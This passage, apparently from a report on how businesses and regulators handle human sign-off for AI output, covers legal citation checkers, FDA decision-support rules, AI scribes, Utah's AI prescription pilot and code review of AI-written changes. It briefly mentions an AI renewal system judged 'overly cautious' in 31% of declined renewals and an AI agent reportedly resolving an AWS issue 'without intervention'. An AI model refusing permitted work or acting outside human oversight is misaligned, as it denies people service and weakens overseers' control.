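The table relies on the vendors' descriptions of their products. Judging by those, a firm that buys Clearbrief or RealityCheck still needs a service such as KeyCite to find out whether a case has been overturned. Charlotin's database also includes lawyers who cited overturned cases.

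These products are unusually good evidence that liability can change software. Clearbrief's chief executive told LawSites that courts were demanding "documented proof", and that the company built the report to give partners that proof. But vendors have mostly added the checks to existing subscriptions, so no separate sales show what lawyers would pay for them. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, an ABA Journal column, Black calls citation checkers an entirely new category of software and lists several free ones and one that starts at $19.99 per document. At that price, and with the 5% risk of a $3,000 fine from the earlier example, a checker would pay for itself if it caught just 14% of the errors that lead to fines. Lawyers should therefore be much more willing to buy automated review than to pay for hours of reading.

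Clearbrief's pitch emphasizes having a record at least as much as catching errors. Its chief executive said an associate or paralegal can do the check for the partner, who "doesn't have to change anything". The Ninth Circuit expects more of whoever signs, quoting a California court's rule that the responsible lawyer must have "personally read and verified" every citation. It also rejected the excuse that subordinates had done the checking. A partner who files the PDF without opening any of the cases has breached that duty, even if every citation is correct.

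A federal judge in California declined to sanction a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case that came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service, because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. A saved citation-checking report might support the same argument and reduce a penalty, but it might defeat the argument if its notes show that someone saw a red flag and ignored it.

### How well automated checks work

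The best-known independent test of legal AI tools examined the answers they write, not citation checkers. As UNC Law Library notes, Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that specialist research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. They counted an answer as wrong if it cited a real case that did not support it. Some vendors had counted only invented cases. By that definition, a tool that cited the same real case in every answer would never hallucinate. The queries were run in 2024 and vendors have since rebuilt their products, so the figures describe older versions. They still help explain how a lawyer like the one in *Farris* could get false quotations from a tool he had reason to trust.

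*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in legal briefs. Its benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022. The researchers planted errors in half of them and added 300 AI-written statements of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. Each model had to mark the false passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best when it could search a free legal database and the web for up to 30 steps.

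It achieved a recall of 82.8%. Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds, so it is another name for the catch rate. Precision is the share of the checker's warnings that are correct, and GPT-5's was only 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.476 × 0.828 / (0.476 + 0.828) ≈ 0.605

F1 falls if either precision or recall is low, so a checker can't get a good score by flagging everything. In a set of briefs with 100 false passages, GPT-5 would find about 83 and raise about 91 false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings at a careful firm, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contained an error and most real briefs have far fewer. Reviewers who keep finding that flagged citations are correct may stop looking closely, as developers do with permission prompts.

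The results also varied by type of error, as Liu and colleagues report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*.

| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page reference is wrong | 18.2% |

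The inaccurate quotations in LePhantomCite have only one or two words replaced with synonyms, so wholly invented quotations like those in *Fletcher* should be easier to find. GPT-5 missed most wrong page references because free databases often lack the official page numbers. These databases also don't record whether a case is still good law, and LePhantomCite doesn't test for that.

Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and they would probably do better on at least some of this test. A quarter of the missed errors that the researchers analysed occurred because GPT-5 ran out of steps, often after repeating failed searches, and a more capable model should waste fewer steps. It would still have trouble with cases missing from the database. The test included 129 correct citations that a lookup in the free database could not find, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged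 24% of them. A commercial product with a fuller database could avoid many of those false alarms even with the same model.

The vendors' descriptions of Clearbrief, RealityCheck and Verify give no recall or false-alarm rates. BriefCatch ran RealityCheck on the brief from *Fletcher*, but the Fifth Circuit had already published a list of that brief's errors, so the test shows only that the product can find some known errors. A law firm choosing between products would learn more by planting errors in its own old briefs and counting how many each product finds.

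### Why the cases kept rising

Courts take months to deal with a bad brief, so many of this year's decisions concern briefs filed before the new products came out. The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed her reply brief around September 2025, and the brief in *LNU* was filed before that October. Clearbrief launched its report in December. If the products work, the effect on Charlotin's count may not be visible until 2027.

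Greater use of AI probably explains much of the rise, but the models that many people use for free also haven't become steadily more reliable. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The best version, from mid-2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, compared with 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and 74% at the higher. Newer models also tend to include more citations per document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify.

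Courts have also become better at noticing errors. In *LNU* the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases, but opponents now have more reason to look. Black describes a New York judge who rebuked a lawyer for failing to report the other side's false citations. Checking products may also increase the number of errors found, since BriefCatch markets RealityCheck to courts and Thomson Reuters offers to analyse an opponent's brief. Charlotin used his own checker, PelAIkan, on a filing in a Kansas case and found at least two invented citations that the judge had not confirmed.

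The people who make most of these errors are also unlikely to buy the products. About 59% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who usually have no commercial legal database and no law licence to lose. Clearbrief designed its report for a partner with associates to do the checking, but half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had only one lawyer. Price is a weaker explanation for lawyers than for the public, because some checkers are free and BriefCatch includes RealityCheck in its plan for solo practitioners.

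Some lawyers had the means to check their citations but didn't. The lawyer in *Farris* was using a Westlaw product and could have used Westlaw to read the real text of the cases he misquoted. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm. A better checker might have flagged those descriptions, but he already knew there was a problem and had not gone back to read the cases.

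Court filings are mostly public, so researchers could estimate what share of them contain citation errors. They could draw a random sample of briefs from each year, run a citation checker on them and have people check every warning. Comparing firms before and after they bought a citation checker would then show whether the product reduced errors. People would have to do much of the work, because more than half of the warnings would be false if the checker performed like GPT-5.

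## Clinician sign-off in medical software

A doctor often can't check a recommendation from software unless the software shows what it is based on. American law gives vendors a commercial reason to show this. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device rules if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Those rules can include a review before the product goes on sale.

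### How the decision-support exemption works

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, which rules out the kind of radiology AI that the mock jurors read about. It must work from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it, so software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

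The FDA recommends that vendors meet the last condition by describing in plain language what the tool is for, what information it uses, and which data and studies support it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. For example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure could show how the patient's results match each criterion in the guideline and warn that one result is missing from the record.

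| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs, identifies the studies closest to the patient's case and provides the full reports | Exempt |
| Ranks depression treatments without doing either | Regulated as a device |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from routine information | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts the risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |
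| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Regulated as a device |

The first two tools do similar work and differ mainly in what they let the doctor see. The vendor of the depression tool could therefore reduce its regulatory burden by adding a review feature, even if no hospital had asked for one. Few other laws reward vendors so directly for letting users check their tools' output.

The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. But it judges urgency by the tool's intended use, and the vendor doesn't control how much time clinicians have. A tool for choosing arthritis treatments could qualify even if a busy doctor spends ten seconds on each recommendation.

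The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the software's advice, but not that they do so. The FDA says some vendors may need to test whether users can understand the basis for that advice, but it doesn't ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

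The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It takes a similar approach to some risk scores. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interprets this as allowing single recommendations within the exemption. On Gonzalez and Newberger's narrower reading, the software still fails the third condition, and the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules. The guidance supports their reading, so the FDA could change this policy without a new law.

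The drone experiment suggests that a doctor who sees a single recommendation may feel less responsible for the decision than one who chooses from a list, but won't necessarily make a worse decision.

The new guidance also recommends less detailed disclosure. Vendors can summarise their general approach and put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because the 2022 requirements seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought some of its conditions had no clear basis in the statute. Doctors are probably more likely to read a short explanation, but it may omit details that would have revealed an error.

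Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. That is thin support, but there is better evidence for the concern, including the chest X-ray experiment.

### AI scribes and the signed note

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. Other clinicians may rely on that note for years, so a mistake in it can affect later treatment.

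Some AI scribes link the draft to its source. In Abridge, which several large American health systems use, a doctor can select part of the note, read the matching part of the transcript and listen to the recording. This makes a doubtful sentence quick to check. It helps much less with omissions, because the doctor can't select a symptom that is missing from the note.

The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, gave thousands of doctors an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) reports an average score of 48 out of 50 for a sample of 35 notes. It also describes a visit in which the doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination and the scribe recorded the examination as done. A doctor should notice this error when reading the note soon after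 the visit, but may miss it when signing the whole day's notes in the evening.

The group later reported that scribes had saved almost 16,000 hours over about 2.6 million visits, or roughly 22 seconds per visit. That figure already accounts for the time doctors spent editing. If careful checking took an extra half minute per visit, it would eliminate the saving. Many doctors say that scribes make their work less tiring, which gives hospitals a reason to buy them even if they save no time.

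Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors using either scribe said that clinically significant errors appeared "occasionally". These reports include only the errors doctors noticed, so they can't show how many others doctors signed off on. The amount of editing can't show this either, since doctors may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because they didn't read it.

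Hospitals' contracts with AI scribe vendors are mostly private, but NHS England published guidance in 2025 that asks organisations to choose products that meet its standards for clinical safety and data protection, and to have clinicians review the output before acting on it. This creates demand for an editing screen and safety documents. To check whether doctors are reading the notes, a hospital could also compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, if the vendor has kept them.

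### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Insurers also need clinicians' signatures, because many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported how the insurer Cigna handled this requirement, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When the claim didn't match the list, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

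At 1.2 seconds each, signing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the signatures cost $15,000. Spending two minutes on each file would take 10,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. Mistaken denials mostly cost patients and their doctors money, so Cigna had little financial reason to pay for the longer review.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, didn't use AI, and only reviewed care patients had already received. The software applied a simple matching rule, so the case provides little evidence about the accuracy of AI. But it is strong evidence that a legal duty to involve a doctor can lead a company to build a tool that lets doctors sign quickly. The 1.2-second figure came from Cigna's own records, which illustrates why a company might not want a detailed audit trail.

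California responded to concerns about automated denials with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, whether or not the software uses AI. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

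The law sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a batch denial like Cigna's would be difficult to defend. Thirty seconds might be enough for a simple claim but far too short for a complicated one. California does set deadlines for insurers' decisions, including 72 hours for urgent requests. These deadlines give an insurer with too few reviewers a legal reason to speed up reviews, and no equally precise rule requires it to slow down.

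Other states word their rules differently. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Arizona's rule addresses batch signing more directly, although it also doesn't specify how long the review should take.

Insurers need a doctor to review denials but not approvals. If a review takes $5 of a doctor's time, an insurer saves nothing by denying a $4 claim. A law that made these reviews slower would therefore lead insurers to approve more small claims automatically, even if the doctors never found a mistake in a proposed denial.

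### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether a routine medical decision needs a clinician's approval. The state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old prescription or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. But the original drug list includes blood thinners and a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, so some mistakes could be serious.

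The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after the renewal reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

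Doctronic's founders have described a different schedule. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, which would mean many more reviews. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company plans to check 10% of cases in the second stage.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for an immediate suspension of the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That answered the board's immediate concern, but the pilot is designed to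 eventually remove this review.

Doctors outside Doctronic may not be able to provide the missing oversight, because Utah's agreement doesn't require the company to tell the original prescriber that its AI has renewed a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and the state later listed better record access among its improvements to the pilot.

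### What the pilot has found so far

About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. The published results cover roughly the first five months and come from Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

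So for every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician would approve 910, the second would approve about 60 more, and neither would approve the remaining 30 on the information available. In the final stage, a 10% sample would include about three of those 30, and the pharmacy would already have the prescriptions by the time they were reviewed. These cases aren't necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and that the disagreements reported so far carried at most minor to moderate risk. It also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

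Physicians also considered the AI "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals, but this may also let more doubtful ones through.

Doctronic has advertised a much higher rate of agreement, 99.2%. That figure comes from its own study comparing the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care visits, and it doesn't measure prescription renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but two physicians who miss the same problem would also agree. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help find such errors.

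The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be slightly above 1%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two stages does, the rate could still be about one in 400.

Utah has since set a clearer standard for another company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians, and later more than 99%, before it can advance. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists the rate of agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's standard if both companies measured agreement in the same way. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had added two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and two large Utah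 health systems had joined the programme.

### Whether insurance can replace the signature

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. The state's agreement doesn't list insurance among the company's obligations, but it preserves patients' right to sue. It also protects clinicians from professional discipline if they are only the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore name a clinician who hasn't reviewed it and doesn't risk their licence over it.

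If Doctronic handled 100,000 renewals a year and a physician took two minutes to review each one, at $150 an hour, reviewing them all would cost $500,000 and reviewing 10% would cost $50,000. Reviewing only 10% would save Doctronic money as long as its insurance premiums and uninsured losses rose by less than $450,000. An insurer that believes physicians prevent expensive mistakes can charge more for unreviewed renewals or refuse to cover them. Otherwise, the insurance policy makes it cheaper for Doctronic to remove the physician.

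The insurer has little experience to base that price on. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has asked them to. An executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics for *AI on Trial* (2025) that some insurers were introducing special AI cover, particularly for practices that rely heavily on these tools. But malpractice insurance has always covered doctors who could also lose their licences, and the AI in Utah has no licence.

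The law could also require a physician even if the insurer doesn't. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Software that renews a prescription without a clinician would probably fail the FDA's test for decision support, because no professional reviews the basis for its decision. Doctronic therefore depends on regulators' continued restraint as well as on its insurance.

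In the results published so far, a physician approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it. The insurer was covering an AI whose decisions a physician checked, so these results can't show whether the insurance policy works as a substitute for that check. The later stages could, if Utah publishes the rate of harmful renewals and the insurer's claims and premiums, along with how often physicians agree with the AI.

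## Company and open-source rules for reviewing AI-written code

Software companies adopted human review of code changes largely by choice, years before AI wrote much code. In medicine, by contrast, laws and regulators mostly decide when a clinician must approve what software proposes. A bad code change can take down a company's own website, so the company that pays for the review also bears much of the loss when the review misses a problem. If any businesses want human review without being required to have it, software companies should be among them.

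### What pull requests are for

A developer usually works on a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues which lines would change. They can comment, ask for corrections and approve the change before someone merges it into the main version. A pull request covers a finished piece of work that the reviewer can test before it reaches customers, whereas a permission prompt covers a single command while an agent is working.

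The most obvious purpose of code review is reliability, since a second developer may notice a mistake the first one missed. Reviewers also learn how the code works, which helps if something breaks while the author is away. A rule against merging one's own changes improves security because it prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, from inserting harmful code alone.

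The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors commonly check whether one person could change the accounting software without anyone else's approval, although the act has no rule about pull requests. Under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, a company that reviews its payment software manually must use a reviewer other than the author and get management's approval before releasing the change.

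AI agents make it less clear who the author of a code change is. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the agent's pull request, the record shows an author and an approver, but only one person was involved. To preserve the existing control of review by a second person, GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025 with a rule that developers can't approve pull requests they asked the agent to make.

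### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on internal emails and briefings about the outages. One briefing described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to require senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

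Amazon disputed most of this. It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and noted that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

The two accounts of the outages conflict less than they appear to. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote none of the code. The accounts also cover different periods. Amazon's statement covers outages from about a week, while *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the briefing traced the pattern back to the third quarter of the previous year. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported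 that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide the cause, or a colleague may have thought the first draft was wrong.

The reported sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial, because the company specifically told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval. But Amazon may have tightened review without singling out AI. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, says that a temporary reset required engineers to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the reset affected roughly 335 systems. If the requirements applied to every change to those systems,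 whether or not AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new rule for engineers using AI.

Later coverage doesn't settle the matter. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* both state the senior sign-off rule as fact, but The Decoder's source is the Financial Times, and Wharton's newsletter gives no separate evidence.

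A similar argument had taken place a few weeks earlier, when the Financial Times linked Amazon's coding tool Kiro to a December disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed an employee's error in setting access controls and said this could have happened with any tool. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to The Stack. AWS added safeguards afterwards but denied that the agent was the cause.

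Amazon sells AI coding tools and urges its own engineers to use them, so it has a commercial reason to play down the tools' part in an outage. It also knows far more about the incidents than any reporter. Amazon told The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that outsiders could analyse. Settling the question would require the number of changes made with and without AI, the share of each that caused an incident, and some measure of how risky the changes were.

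The best-supported conclusion is that the outages led Amazon to require more human review of changes to its most critical systems, at least for a while. That fits the economic prediction that companies will pay for review when they would bear a large loss themselves. The requirement is much weaker evidence that Amazon wanted extra review because AI was involved.

### What happened to review when output doubled

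*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the kind of data missing from the Amazon case. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized business software company that gave its developers AI tools with no spending limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

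The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. In the researchers' main estimate, each developer's own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

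The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these figures to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month.

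| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |

People in this example still commented on more changes than before. The median reviewer in the study commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and most of the extra code got a quick approval or no human review.

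A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to add, especially if an automated reviewer had already pointed out the small problems. A careless approval leaves the same record, and that record is enough for a company that only needs a second person's name for its auditors.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

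These are coarse measures. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change that caused it, and a company may repair a fault without reverting anything. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

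If quality did hold up, many of the reviews the company gave up may have been catching very little. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, or newer models may have made fewer mistakes. The company made all these changes at roughly the same time, so the data can't separate these explanations.

The target probably pushed the company towards lighter review, because an engineer who spends an afternoon examining a colleague's code adds nothing to their own count of merged pull requests. Amazon's engineering leaders acknowledged a similar problem in an internal memo in October 2026, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warned of harm if teams treat them as targets, though they added that such measures have tracked useful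 output well so far. Counting reviews would not fix the problem either, because a two-second approval would count as much as a careful review.

### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Reviewers slowed work down at He and colleagues' company. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered sooner because more of them skipped this kind of review. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision, even after the researchers allowed for their size.

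In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for bottlenecks across the software industry. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting every type of tool raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

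Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% figure includes agents that work alone on a task. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If the two count equally, output is

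Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-assisted work and H is the human effort that follows it, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited AI-written code would raise it by no more than 26%. Output can't double unless human effort rises by more than about 59%, however much code AI writes. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the ceiling exists for any weights as long as human effort has a weight above zero.

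However, H includes much more than review, such as deciding what to build, testing it with users and launching it. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Most of the drop from 741% to 20% therefore happened before a pull request existed, so reviewers could not have caused it. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and developers throw some of it away.

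Release counts can also hide progress, because a team that releases a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. Even if review were instant, customers might not want more software. Across four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in the total use of apps in their first three months.

Human review is probably a bottleneck in companies that require it for every change, but these figures don't show how much it limits output. They also cover mostly public code, and many hobby projects have no second person to review changes. When review becomes the constraint, a business may let more changes skip human review, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, even though it had ample money and a strong interest in working software.

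### Bans, disclosure and understanding in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. The maintainers who review those changes are often volunteers, and they can't count on a contributor being around next month to fix a fault. AI adds to their work, because a contributor who chooses to use it can now produce in five minutes a change that takes a maintainer 40 minutes to assess.

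Some projects banned AI-generated code. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted to forbid contributions made with generative AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a similar policy in 2025, mainly for legal reasons. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's maintainers doubted that anyone could do so for a model's output. Bans like these are only partly about the burden of review, and a better model would not remove the copyright concern.

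A ban on AI-written code saves maintainers time if people obey it. But maintainers can't reliably tell good AI-written code from human code, so the ban mostly stops honest contributors and careless ones whose work is easy to recognise. The project also loses any useful changes the honest contributors would have made with AI.

Disclosure rules are less strict. Fedora, another version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that lets people contribute with AI's help if they take responsibility for the result and disclose significant use. Reviewers can also use AI, but it can't make the final judgment on a contribution. A label helps a maintainer decide where to look harder, but it doesn't make the code quicker to read. Labels will also become less useful as more contributors use AI for nearly everything. At He and colleagues' company, a label that applied to 90% of changes would hardly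 help a reviewer decide which ones to read.

A third approach requires a person who understands the change. LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs, expects contributors to read and review AI-written code before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. The Linux kernel's guidance requires a person, not an AI agent, to add the line that certifies a contribution. That person must also review the code and take responsibility for it.

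A rule that contributors must be able to explain AI-written code moves the first review back to the person who saved time by using AI. It is also easier to enforce than a ban, because a maintainer can ask why a change handles an error the way it does and reject it if the contributor doesn't know. But a contributor could paste the question into a chatbot, and the maintainer would then spend time on that answer too. The rule works best where contributors care about their reputation in the project.

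None of these projects buys an AI tool from a vendor, so their policies are weak evidence of what businesses will pay for. They do show that people who have to review code, but save no effort through AI, want contributors to send less code or check it first, rather than a faster approval screen.

### When software approves the change

Companies can reduce the work of reviewing code by letting software approve some changes on its own. Before AI agents, many teams merged routine updates automatically if the tests passed. AI reviewers can handle a wider range of changes because they read the code and comment on it. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* contrasts Amazon's reported emphasis on human expertise with Anthropic's Code Review, which looks for bugs and vulnerabilities. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, their company began sending some pull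 requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Deciding which changes are low-risk is the hard part. Size is a poor guide, since a one-line change to access settings can disrupt a whole service, but a thousand lines of new documentation can't. A safer rule would depend on what the code controls and how quickly the company could undo a mistake. It might let software approve changes to a help page's wording but require a person to approve anything that affects payments or passwords. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

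An AI reviewer may also have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code. If both misinterpret the customer's request, the reviewer may not catch the mistake. A colleague who attended the customer meeting could notice it at once. However, an AI reviewer checks the 50th change of the day as closely as the first.

The rules differ in who does the checking and who bears the cost.

| Rule | Who does most of the review | Who else bears a cost |
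|---|---|---|
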